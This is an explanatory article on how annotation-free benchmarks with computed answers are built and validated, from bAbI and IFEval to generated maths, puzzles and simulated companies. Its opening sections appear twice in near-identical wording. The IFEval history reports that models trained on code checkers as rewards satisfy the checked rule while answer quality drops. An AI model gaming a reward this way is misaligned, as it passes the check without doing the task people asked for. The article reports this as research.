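# Annotation-free benchmarks with automatically verifiable answers: how they are built and what they can and cannot validate

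## What is a benchmark whose answers are computed rather than labelled?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of a set of tasks, a method for grading what a system does with each one, and a score for comparing systems. Most recent benchmarks test language models, the programs behind chatbots, or agents, which are language models that can also run code, edit files or operate a website. An item is one question or task, together with whatever the grader needs to mark it.

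Every benchmark needs a way to judge the replies to its items. Traditionally people provide it through annotation, which means writing an answer key, labelling examples, or marking the replies. In an annotation-free benchmark, people don't annotate individual items, because programs write each question and compute either its answer or a test that any acceptable answer must pass.

Descriptions of benchmarks often blur together who writes the question, where the correct answer comes from, and who or what grades the reply. These vary independently. For example, a multiple-choice exam marked by a machine still has questions and an answer key written by people.

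| Item | Who writes the question | Where the correct answer comes from | Who or what grades the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled quiz question | A person | A person, who writes it in the key | Code that compares the reply with the key |
| Generated arithmetic problem | A program that fills numbers into a template | A program that does the sum | Code that compares the reply with the computed result |
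| Coding task from a software repository | Whoever reported the problem; a script collects the reports | Tests that programmers wrote, which define what counts as fixed | Code that runs the tests |
| Freelance project | The client who wrote the brief | No single correct answer; a professional's work may serve as a yardstick | People who judge the result |

The coding row is harder to classify. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes how SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, builds each item from a bug report or request on GitHub, a snapshot of the project's code, and a set of tests. Grading is fully automatic, but it relies on tests that were all written by people.

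Automatic grading is the norm. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The most common source of items was new handcrafting by the benchmark's creators, used in 43.3% of the benchmarks. But 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the grading, and only 13.0% used human ratings. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, then, an annotation-free design can mainly save the work of writing the questions and establishing the answers.

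### A worked example

Here is an invented item. Ann is free from 9:00 to 11:00 and from 14:00 to 17:00. Ben is free from 10:00 to 12:00 and from 15:00 to 16:00. Cem is free from 9:00 to 10:30 and from 15:00 to 17:00. What is the earliest hour when all three can meet?

A question like this one comes from a generator, a program that samples the values used in an item. Here, it picks three names from a list, draws free periods for each person, and inserts them into a sentence template. The user supplies a number called a seed, which determines all the random choices, so the same seed always yields the same calendars and a new seed yields new ones. All the items that one template and one generator can produce make up an item family.

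The answer program uses the sampled values, not the English text. For each possible starting time *s*, at half-hour steps, it checks whether every person has a free period from *a* to *b* with *a* ≤ *s* and *s* + 60 minutes ≤ *b*. Starts at 9:00 and 9:30 fail because Ben is busy until 10:00. A 10:00 start suits Ann and Ben, but Cem has to leave at 10:30. For starts from 10:30 to 13:30, either Cem or Ann is unavailable, and for starts at 14:00 and 14:30, Ben is. The first start that works for everyone is 15:00, so the program returns 15:00 to 16:00.

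The checker is the code that decides whether a submitted reply is acceptable. The simplest version compares the reply with the stored answer, but a literal comparison would reject "3 to 4 pm", which is correct. IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tests whether models obey instructions that code can verify, and it has the same problem. If a model has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the line in bold, the asterisks that produce the bold type make a literal match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. A reply passes under the loose score if any of eight versions of it passes, including the original and copies without asterisks or without the first line. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one. The loose score can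 also accept a reply that breaks a word limit, because removing a line may bring it within the limit.

A checker can also work with no stored answer. It uses the calendars to test whether the slot the model proposes lasts an hour and falls inside a free period for each person. Suppose the question asked for any half hour that suits all three. Then 10:00, 15:00 and 15:30 are all correct starting times. A checker that stores only "10:00" would mark the other two wrong, while one that tests the proposed slot against the calendars would accept all three. Tasks with many good solutions more or less require this design, which is why TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trip planning, tests each plan against a list of constraints.

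Either way, grading is deterministic, so the same submission always gets the same verdict. This is not guaranteed with a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

A solver has to find a good answer among many candidates, while a checker only has to look at one. In the meeting example, finding 15:00 took a scan of the day, but confirming that it suits everyone takes three look-ups. Factoring is the extreme case. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that anyone can multiply two 1000-digit primes and confirm in a split second that someone else has recovered them, though recovering them from the product is practically impossible.

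How much easier an answer is to check than to produce depends heavily on what the checker has beforehand. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that preparation can widen this gap. Programming-exercise sites such as Leetcode write test cases in advance, so submitted programs are quick to check. For "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous ones helps, but some replies would still need looking up. This dependence is clearer in competition mathematics. Kim observes in *rethinking verifiability* that a short final answer is easy to check for someone who has the true one, but that without it checking becomes almost as hard as solving.

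The wording of the question also affects how hard an answer is to check. Checking that everyone is free at 15:00 involves one slot, but checking that 15:00 is the *earliest* common hour also means ruling out every slot before it. For a checker with no stored answer, that amounts to redoing the solver's work. With three calendars the extra work is negligible. For a delivery route through several hundred towns, it is trivial to confirm that the route visits every town, but it may be infeasible to confirm that no shorter route exists. Benchmark designers can sometimes avoid this problem by starting from the answer, as the person who chose the two primes did.

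### How much human work is left

"Annotation-free" is a matter of degree. A program computed the answer "15:00 to 16:00", but a person decided that meetings start on the hour or half hour, that Ben can attend a meeting that ends exactly when his free period does, and that the generator should discard calendars with no common hour. These decisions take little work per item because one person makes them once for the whole family. However, a wrong rule can spoil thousands of items, whereas a wrong label spoils only one.

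*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators with matching checkers that is close to fully automatic. One of its design rules is that verifying a task "requires no human judgment". People wrote the generators and chose what makes an item hard, but they don't need to look at the items.

IFEval is further from being annotation-free, although code does all its grading. It attaches one to three instructions at random to a basic request, drawing on 25 checkable types such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. A language model then removed illogical combinations and rephrased the rest, and people checked and edited the prompts one by one. The final set has 541 prompts, few enough for a person to read. Its successor, IFBench, also used human annotators, who confirmed that each constraint suited its request, because a rule about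 code makes no sense in a request for a summary.

### From bAbI to IFEval and after

The best-known early generated test for language is bAbI, a set of 20 question families that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) at Facebook AI Research presented in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. A program moves characters and objects between rooms in a small simulated world and uses a simple grammar to turn the events into sentences. The program then generates a question, such as where the football is, and reads the answer off the state of the simulated world. Each family isolates one skill, such as counting, negation or chaining three facts together. The vocabulary was only about 150 words, and Weston and colleagues warned that the tasks were no substitute for real data. By the end of 2016, *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) had reported a system that solved all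 20 families given 10,000 training examples. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (2017) then reported that a single step of reasoning was enough even for the three-fact questions, which suggested that models were exploiting superficial patterns. Consistent with this, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dyna-bAbI* that models with over 99% accuracy on the original tasks lost 30 to 80% when new questions combined the same skills in unfamiliar ways. *BABILong* (2024) reuses the bAbI facts by scattering them through very long texts, and the leading models still had room to improve on its three-fact task according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026). Researchers who want a broader range of generated reasoning questions can now use libraries like Reasoning Gym.

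IFEval brought code-based checking to open-ended writing, where the usual alternatives were human graders, who are slow and expensive, and model judges, who may be wrong. About two years later, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reported that even small models, with as few as 2 billion parameters, were scoring above 80%, and attributed this to overfitting to IFEval's 25 instruction types. The paper introduced a replacement, IFBench, with 58 new constraints, on which leading models of the time scored below 50%. Developers had meanwhile started to use such checkers as training rewards, which exposed a weakness that new constraints do not fix. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained one small model this way, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Because the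 code checks only the rule, models trained like this tend to satisfy the rule at the expense of the answer, for example when asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduced the latest successor, LIFT-Bench, which asks for a whole document with separate constraints on each section and includes the required content in the score. Code cannot grade content, so a model judge does, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.73 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. The central trade-off in this line of work seems to me to be that the more of the real task a score covers, the harder it is to keep the grading mechanical.

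## What is a benchmark whose answers are computed rather than labelled?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks, a method for grading a system's work on each task, and a score for comparing systems. Most recent benchmarks test either language models, which are the programs behind chatbots, or agents, which are language models that can also run code, edit files or operate a website. An item is one question or task, together with whatever the grader needs to mark it.

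To score replies to a benchmark, people traditionally write an answer key, label examples, or mark the replies by hand. This work is called annotation. An annotation-free benchmark doesn't need it for individual items, because a program writes each question and works out either the answer or a test that any acceptable answer must pass.

Descriptions of benchmarks often fail to distinguish who writes the question, where the correct answer comes from, and who or what grades the reply. These vary independently. For example, a machine can mark a multiple-choice exam even though people wrote the questions and the answer key.

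| Item | Who writes the question | Where the correct answer comes from | Who or what grades the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled quiz question | A person | A person, who writes it in the key | Code that compares the reply with the key |
| Generated arithmetic problem | A program that fills numbers into a template | A program that does the sum | Code that compares the reply with the computed result |
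| Coding task from a software repository | Whoever reported the problem; a script collects the reports | Tests that programmers wrote, which define what counts as fixed | Code that runs the tests |
| Freelance project | The client who wrote the brief | No single correct answer; a professional's work may serve as a yardstick | People who judge the result |

The coding row is hard to classify because the grading is fully automatic but people wrote the tests. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, builds each item from a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub, a snapshot of the project's code, and a set of tests (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026, *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*).

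Most language-model benchmarks already use some automatic grading. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the grading, while only 13.0% used human ratings. The most common source of items was the benchmark's own creators, who handcrafted new ones for 43.3% of the benchmarks. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, then, an annotation-free design can save work mainly in writing the questions and establishing the answers.

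### A worked example

Here is an invented item. Ann is free from 9:00 to 11:00 and from 14:00 to 17:00. Ben is free from 10:00 to 12:00 and from 15:00 to 16:00. Cem is free from 9:00 to 10:30 and from 15:00 to 17:00. What is the earliest hour when all three can meet?

A program called a generator produces a question like this by sampling the values for an item. It picks three names from a list, draws free periods for each person, and inserts them into a sentence template. The user supplies a number, called a seed, that determines all the random choices, so the same seed always produces the same calendars and a new seed produces new ones. An item family is all the items that one template and one generator can produce.

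The answer program uses the sampled values, not the English text. For each possible starting time *s*, at half-hour steps, it tests whether every person has a free period from *a* to *b* such that *a* ≤ *s* and *s* + 60 minutes ≤ *b*. Starts at 9:00 and 9:30 fail because Ben is busy until 10:00. A 10:00 start suits Ann and Ben, but Cem has to leave at 10:30. Starts from 10:30 to 13:30 fail because either Cem or Ann is unavailable, and starts at 14:00 and 14:30 fail because Ben is unavailable. The first start that works for everyone is 15:00, so the program returns 15:00 to 16:00.

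The checker is the code that decides whether a submitted reply is acceptable. The simplest version compares the reply with the stored answer, but a literal comparison would reject "3 to 4 pm", which is correct. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that code can verify. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the line in bold, and the asterisks that produce the bold type make a literal match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict score and a loose one. Under the loose score, a reply passes if any of eight versions of it passes, including the original and copies without asterisks or without the first line. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one. The loose score can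 also accept wrong replies, since a reply that breaks a word limit may pass once the code has cut a line.

A checker can also work with no stored answer. It checks that the slot the model proposes lasts an hour and falls inside a free period in each person's calendar. If the question instead asked for any half hour that suits all three people, 10:00, 15:00 and 15:30 would all be correct starting times, and a checker that stored only "10:00" would wrongly reject the other two. When a task has many good solutions, designers more or less have to test the properties of an answer, so TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trip planning, checks each plan against a list of constraints.

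Either way, the grading is deterministic, so the same submission always gets the same verdict. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, may give the same submission different verdicts.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

A solver has to find a good answer among many candidates, while a checker only has to look at one. Factoring is the extreme case. Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but anyone can multiply a proposed pair and confirm the answer in a split second (Cook, 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*). In the meeting example, finding 15:00 took a scan of the day, but confirming that it suits everyone takes three look-ups.

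The gap between the difficulty of solving a problem and that of checking an answer depends heavily on what the checker has beforehand. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that preparation can widen it. Programming-exercise sites such as Leetcode write test cases in advance, so submitted programs can be checked quickly. For "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous ones helps, but some replies would still need looking up. In competition mathematics, Kim observes in *rethinking verifiability* that a short final answer is easy to check for someone who has the true one, and that checking without it is almost as hard as solving the problem.

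The wording of a question also affects how hard its answer is to check. To check that everyone is free at 15:00, a program only has to look at one slot, but to check that 15:00 is the *earliest* common hour without a stored answer, it must also rule out every earlier slot, which amounts to redoing the solver's work. The extra work is negligible with three calendars. For a delivery route through several hundred towns, confirming that the route visits every town is trivial, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be very hard. Benchmark designers can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing the answer first and building the question from it, as the person who chose the two primes did.

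### How much human work is left

"Annotation-free" is a matter of degree. A program computed the answer "15:00 to 16:00", but a person decided that meetings start on the hour or half hour, that Ben can attend a meeting that ends exactly when his free period does, and that the generator should discard calendars with no common hour. These decisions take little work per item, since one person makes them once for the whole family of items. They are also riskier than a single label, because a wrong rule can spoil thousands of items instead of one.

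*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 task generators with matching checkers. Producing and checking items is almost fully automatic, and one design rule is that every task "requires no human judgment" to verify. People wrote the generators and chose what makes an item hard, but they don't need to look at the items.

IFEval is less automated, although code does all its grading. Each prompt combines a basic request with one to three instructions chosen at random from 25 checkable types, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. A language model removed illogical combinations and rephrased the rest, and people then checked and edited each prompt, producing a final set of 541. For its successor, IFBench, annotators confirmed that each constraint suited its request, because a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary.

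### From bAbI to IFEval and after

The best-known early generated test for language is bAbI, a set of 20 question families that Weston, Bordes and colleagues introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). A program moves characters and objects between rooms in a small simulated world and uses a simple grammar to turn the events into sentences. It then generates a question, such as where the football is, and computes the answer from the state of the world. Each family isolates one skill, such as counting, negation or chaining three facts together. The vocabulary was about 150 words, and Weston and colleagues warned that the tasks were no substitute for real data. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) reported a system that solved all 20 families given 10,000 training examples. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (2017) showed that a single step of reasoning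 was enough even for the three-fact questions, which suggested that models might be exploiting superficial patterns. In *Dyna-bAbI* (2021), Tamari, Richardson and colleagues found that models with over 99% accuracy on the original tasks lost 30 to 80% when new questions combined the same skills in unfamiliar ways. *BABILong* (2024) scatters the bAbI facts through very long texts, and even leading models fell short of a perfect score on its three-fact task, according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026). Researchers can now use libraries like Reasoning Gym to generate reasoning questions more generally.

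IFEval brought code-based checking to open-ended writing, which is otherwise usually graded by humans, who are slow and expensive, or by model judges, which may be wrong. Less than two years later, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reported that models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on it, and attributed this to overfitting to its 25 instruction types. The paper introduced a replacement, IFBench, with 58 new constraints, on which leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50%. Developers had meanwhile begun to use such checkers as training rewards, which exposed a weakness that new constraints do not fix: the code checks whether a response follows the rule, but not whether it is otherwise good. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained one small model this way, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score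 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, models trained this way tend to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduced the latest successor, LIFT-Bench, which asks for a whole document, usually with separate constraints on each section, and includes the required content in the score. Simple code cannot grade content, so a model judge does, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.73 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect.

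### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) describes the most familiar kind, test-retest reliability, as the stability of scores over time. Deterministic grading removes variation caused by the grader, but the system under test still varies from run to run, and a new draw from the generator may be slightly easier than the last. Goldstein and colleagues ran every LIFT-Bench item eight times and reported the margin of error. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

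Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Suppose someone published a thousand meeting-slot items as a test of planning. A perfect score would show that a model can read a handful of free periods and find where they overlap. It would not show that the model can work out who might move a lunch, which organising a real meeting also requires. The score may also depend on formatting, since a model that finds the right slot but writes it in a form the checker cannot parse loses the mark. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on them would not predict how a model copes with larger numbers. Any claim based on a score therefore needs its own defence, because the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim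 and poor evidence for a broad one.

Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast results on other tasks or in use. Establishing it requires results from outside the benchmark, not just inspection of the items. Tamari and colleagues compared bAbI with SQuAD, a widely used reading test that people wrote. Pre-training, which means first training a model on a large body of general text, brought large gains on SQuAD. On many bAbI tasks, models scored perfectly with or without it, so a researcher who looked only at bAbI would have seen little reason to pre-train. Tamari and colleagues also generated harder questions from the same simulated world, and models ranked in much the same order on these as on SQuAD. A single outside test is thin evidence, but it suggests that the problem was bAbI's particular tasks and not the fact that a program wrote them.

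## How are questions generated together with their answers?

The meeting-slot generator only had to draw free periods and search the day for a slot. Generators for competition mathematics or company data are harder to write because every question they produce must make sense and have exactly one right answer. How designers ensure this depends largely on whether the facts in the question come from a formula, the rules of a puzzle, a public database, a simulated company or a live one.

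### Turning a published problem into a family

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, start from a published problem with a known answer. A language model, which they call the teacher, turns the problem into a specification *S* = (*T*, *G*, *V*). *T* is a template, meaning the text of the question with slots for the quantities that can change. *G* is the generator and *V* is the answer program. To draw one item, the system computes

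*θ* ← *G*(*r*),  *x* = *T*(*θ*),  (*b*, *y*) = *V*(*θ*)

where *r* is a source of random numbers, *θ* is the set of values for the slots, *x* is the finished question and *y* is its answer. The flag *b* marks whether the values are valid, and the system discards the draw if they are not. Because *T* and *V* receive the same *θ*, the wording and the answer rest on the same numbers.

The smallest example begins with the problem "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain?" The template has slots for the two names and the two numbers. The generator draws two different names and values of *n* and *k* such that 0 < *k* < *n* < 100. The answer program rechecks these constraints and returns *n* − *k*. Before accepting the specification, the system runs the answer program on the original values, *n* = 5 and *k* = 2, and it must return the published answer, 3. This tests the program against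 a problem that people have already solved, but only on one input, so a faulty program that returned *k* + 1 would also pass.

Further checks close some of this gap. The code must run on sampled values, and a language model reads each finished question for contradictions and ambiguity. When a check fails, the teacher gets feedback and tries again, up to 20 times per problem. If every attempt fails, the system restates the original problem and flags the copy, as it did for 11 of the 100 problems in a hard set called Beyond-AIME. People only audit the finished items. They write no templates or code, which keeps the cost to about $11 per competition problem.

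VeRA has two modes. VeRA-E ("equivalent") keeps the computation and changes the numbers, names, wording or language. VeRA-H ("hardened") changes the computation, so it needs a new answer program. For example, if Alice buys *m* more apples at the end of the apple problem, the new program returns *n* − *k* + *m*.

A geometry problem from the 2024 AIME shows why changing the computation is riskier. Triangle *ABC* has an inscribed circle with centre *I* and radius *r* = 6, and a circumscribed circle with centre *O* and radius *R* = 13. The lines *IA* and *OI* are perpendicular, and the task is to find *AB* · *AC*. In any triangle, *OI*² = *R*(*R* − 2*r*) and *AB* · *AC* = *IA*² + 4*Rr*. The right angle gives *IA*² = *R*² − *OI*² = 2*Rr*, so the answer is 6*Rr* = 468. In equivalent mode, the system can change the radii to *R* = 89 and *r* = 22, translate the question into Spanish, and compute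 the new answer, 11,748, with the same formula.

In hardened mode, the teacher replaces the right angle with a variable angle, and the answer program finds *IA* from the law of cosines. One candidate has *R* = 15, *r* = 5 and an angle of 60° between *IA* and *OI*. If angle *AIO* is 60°, then *IA*² = 300 and the answer is 600. But the two lines also cross at 60° when angle *AIO* is 120°, and then the answer is 375. The original problem had no such ambiguity, because both angles at a perpendicular crossing are 90°. The question must specify which angle is 60°, and the answer program must use the same one. Running the code won't reveal a mismatch, because it returns a number either way.

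A hardened problem also has no published answer to check against. Cheng and colleagues instead test whether a second model, acting as judge, can tell the program's answer from wrong ones. The judge sees the question five times, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly altered one, and the item passes if at least four of the five verdicts are right. On 50 items that people had also judged, this rule accepted one bad item and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five verdicts to be right accepted no bad items but rejected 14 good ones. The looser rule keeps more items but leaves more bad ones for human auditors to catch. The auditors rejected about a quarter of the hardened candidates at first reading.

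### Writing the generators by hand

The Reasoning Gym library consists of hand-written generators and verifiers. Stojanovski and colleagues divide the settings into three kinds: those that change an item's difficulty, such as the number of points in a graph; structural ones, such as the type of constraint; and stylistic ones, such as names. Each item includes its settings and, usually, its solution.

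One family of benchmarks generates puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. In a sample item, "sages" tell the truth and "fools" lie. Zoey claims that Riley is a fool, and Riley claims that at least one of them is a sage. If Riley were a fool, Zoey's claim would be true, so Zoey would be a sage. But then Riley's claim would also be true, and fools always lie. So Riley is a sage and Zoey is a fool. A program can confirm that this is the only solution by trying all four combinations of roles.

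A programmer can guarantee that a 4×4 Sudoku has a solution by filling the grid first and then blanking cells, but the solution may not be unique. The sample puzzle keeps only four numbers, which happen to force all the others. If the generator had kept only the four 1s, swapping every 2 with every 3 in the solution would give another valid grid. The programmer must either reject puzzles with several solutions or write a verifier that checks answers against the rules of Sudoku instead of the stored grid.

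In the shortest-path family, the solver must find a shortest route through a grid in which each cell has a 40% chance of being blocked. Some grids have no route, and for these the template specifies "infeasible" as the answer. A grid can also have several shortest routes. The sample grid has only one (up, right, right), but unblocking a single cell beside the start would create three, and a fair verifier would have to accept them all. The template's last line mistakenly requests the *length* of the path, although the expected answer is a list of directions. This error appears in every item in the family, though earlier instructions make the format clear enough.

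### Imitating an existing benchmark

A hand-written generator can produce correct items that differ from the ones people already use. Moffitt (2025) tried to avoid this in *ARC-GEN*, which has a hand-coded generator for each of the 400 training puzzles in the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a solver sees pairs of coloured input and output grids, usually three to five, and has to infer the rule that connects them.

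In one puzzle, the input shows three pink rectangles on a light-blue background, some with holes. The output adds a green border around each rectangle and fills the holes with yellow. Moffitt's generator picks random sizes and positions for three rectangles, and starts again if they overlap or sit so close that their borders would collide. It then cuts random holes, and starts again if the holes cover fewer than six cells in total. Finally, it colours the input and output grids together. This is easier than solving the puzzle because the program places the rectangles and holes itself, so it doesn't have to recognise them in a picture.

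A generator can be narrower or broader than the original puzzle. If the puzzle includes rectangles with holes, a generator that draws only solid ones is too narrow, because a solution that ignores holes would pass all its tests. RE-ARC, an earlier set of generators for the same 400 puzzles, is deliberately broader and also varies the grid size, the colours and the number of rectangles. This helps with training more general systems but breaks programs written for the original puzzles. Solutions from a third project, BARC, had a success rate of 3.7% on RE-ARC's examples and 100% on ARC-GEN's.

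To guard against narrowness, Moffitt worked out by hand the settings that make each generator reproduce every original example of its puzzle. This is stricter than VeRA's check on one known answer. It proves that the generator can produce the original examples, but not that it produces such examples as often as ARC's author would have. In the rectangle puzzle, the holes in the three original examples cover 6, 18 and 9 cells, and the generator's minimum is six, the smallest of these. With so few examples per puzzle, any claim that a generator matches the distribution they came from is partly a guess.

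The match was close enough for Moffitt's purpose, a 2025 Google contest for the shortest Python program that solves each puzzle. If the organisers had tested entries only on the original examples, contestants could have stored the output grids in compressed form. ARC-GEN supplied 100,000 examples, or about 250 per puzzle, so a program that stored the answers would have been far longer than one that implemented the rule.

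### Computing the answer before writing the question

Puzzle generators invent their facts, but a program that generates questions about the real world can take facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores statements as links between things, such as a mountain and the country it lies in. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) uses Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, to test agents that search the web and calculate.

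The pipeline first picks an entity with numerical properties, such as Mount Fuji. It collects chains of up to two links that lead away from the entity, chooses a suitable formula and computes the answer before any question is written. A language model then writes one clue from each chain. Code checks each clue against its chain, and the relevant Wikipedia article must also support the clue. At least three clues must pass. In a second call, the model combines them into a question that describes the entity without naming it and asks for the result of the calculation. The pipeline discards the question if a rerun of the formula gives a different answer, if the text contains the entity's name or the answer, or if the description is ambiguous.

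People write the formulas and decide which properties each one needs. The language model writes the clues and the wording but never supplies the answer. Code computes the answer from values in the database, so an answer always exists, but whether it is unique depends on the wording.

The formula gives the air pressure at the summit of Mount Fuji as *P*₀ · exp(−*Mgh*/*RT*), where *h* is the height, *T* is the temperature, and the other symbols are physical constants. With *h* = 3,776 metres and a temperature of 15 °C, the pressure is 64.8 kilopascals. A solver who assumed 0 °C would get 63.2 kilopascals, an error of 2.4%, which is more than the 2% that Lee and colleagues accept. The question therefore has to state the temperature as well as identify the mountain.

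Human reviewers judged 76% of 354 generated questions to be valid. Of the 86 faulty ones, 24 had clues that did not single out one entity or were otherwise ambiguous, and 19 contained claims the language model had made up or overstated. In one biochemistry case, the database recorded that scientists had *found* a compound in an organism, and the model wrote that the organism *produced* it. In four more questions, the pipeline left out a step in a chain of facts. For example, Wikidata places Nufenen Pass in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but the question described the pass itself as bordering the Uri Alps. The reviewers often disagreed about such cases, so the first author made the final decisions, and the 76% figure depends partly on that person's strictness.

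The largest group, 30 errors, came from wrong or outdated database values, mostly in company accounts. Such values can make an answer wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. One remedy is to invent a world whose records are correct by definition. Another is to recompute the answer whenever someone takes the test.

### Simulating a company and keeping the log

*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that generates a fictional company's databases and documents by simulating the events that would have produced them. The system then writes questions for agents that analyse data.

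A user describes a business and picks the complications to test. A language model proposes types of events, such as daily sales or a menu change, and the user edits and approves them. The model then translates each type into a short program built from twelve basic operations, such as creating a table, adding rows and writing a document. A scheduler places the events on a virtual calendar. The system runs them in order and records every operation in a log that the agents under test never see.

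In the simplest example, a coffee shop runs for 14 days. On Day 3 it starts recording customers' choice of milk. This event creates a frozen copy of the old sales table, a new column that is empty for earlier sales, and a memo announcing the change. On Day 10 a second memo introduces staff drinks, which appear in the sales table at a price of $0. Counting paid oat-milk drinks requires using the current table and leaving out the free ones. Because the same event changes the tables and produces the memo, they should agree on what happened and when.

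Language models draft both the questions and the programs that compute the answers. Several models then debate each program and can cite the log as evidence. To ensure that an answer exists, the system requires each program to run and return a non-empty result. For the same reason, the visible tables or documents must contain evidence of the complication the question targets. If a question is ambiguous, the system adds constraints such as a date range. It also audits each program against the log, for example by adding rows to an outdated copy of a table to confirm that the answer does not change.

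The log revealed an error in the answer to a question about a simulated retail chain with about 1,000 operational tables. The task included counting Bronze members of the loyalty scheme as of August 21. The first candidate program read members' current status and returned 880. But the log showed that an event on August 26 had overwritten some members' status, while a history table preserved the earlier values. The corrected program returned 826. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, made the same mistake in all 12 runs, so agreement between models would have confirmed the wrong answer.

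In the simulation, the language model broke about 13% of the required relationships between columns or rows when it turned event descriptions into programs, for instance by drawing two related values independently. Some documents also contradict the data. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reference answers remain correct because the system computes them from the finished database, but an agent that trusts a memo over a conflicting table can still answer wrongly. The wording of a question can also leave the answer's format unspecified. In one test setting, 56% of Opus 5.5's failed runs contained the right values in a different layout, such as names in place of ID numbers.

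### Recomputing the answer at test time

When a company tests an agent on its own changing data, fixed answers go out of date. *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing a Python function in place of each answer. When the agent receives a question such as "what were last week's audience sizes", the test system runs the function against the same live database. People write and review these functions, which takes more expert effort than writing a model answer in prose. A question has an answer as long as its function runs, but whoever writes it must make sure that only one answer is correct. For example, "last week" can mean the past seven days or the last full calendar week, and the code implements only one of these.

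The function is deterministic, but the grading is not, because a language model splits the agent's reply and the function's output into single claims and matches them. In one example, it found about 14 claims in the reply, 12 in the output and 5 matches, for a precision of 5/14 (0.36) and a recall of 5/12 (0.42). Splitting the text differently would change both scores.

Tamhane and colleagues tested the method on 53 comparable cases, using a synthetic database that imitates production data. They measured agreement between the automatic verdicts and those of experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Verdicts based on code references scored 0.43, and those based on written instructions for finding the answer scored 0.33. A model that had to devise its own criteria scored −0.38, so it tended to contradict the experts. The results support giving the grader a structured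 reference. However, the functions only looked up a stored specification for each case, so the experiment did not test the central idea of recomputing answers as data changes.

### Seeds and discarded draws

VeRA makes items reproducible by computing a seed for each draw with a hash, a fixed function that turns an input into a number. The input combines the original problem's identifier, the generator's identifier and the draw's index, so item 17 stays the same however many other items someone draws. The generated code may take random numbers only from this seeded source, so no other program can disturb the sequence.

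Systems that depend on outside data or on language models cannot be relied on to regenerate the same benchmark from a seed. DRBencher's pipeline queries Wikidata, which may hold different values next year. SynthCorp made about 2,800 calls to a language model while running its largest simulation, so a seed alone could not guarantee the same company twice, and its designers have to keep the finished database. With live data, nobody can repeat a March test in June unless someone saved the March data.

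A new seed does not always produce a new question. By default, Reasoning Gym's prime-factorisation family uses numbers from 2 to 1,000, so it contains at most 999 different problems.

Generators also discard some draws, which can change the mix of questions. Suppose a generator for the apple problem drew *n* and *k* independently from 1 to 99 and discarded every pair in which *k* was not smaller than *n*. Large values of *n* would survive more often, and the average number of apples would be about 67. If the generator instead drew *n* from 2 to 99 and then picked a smaller *k*, the average would be 50.5. Both versions obey the same constraints and give correct answers, but they produce different tests. Cheng and colleagues' example of a well-built generator uses the second method. To get two different numbers, it draws one and then picks the other from the remaining values.

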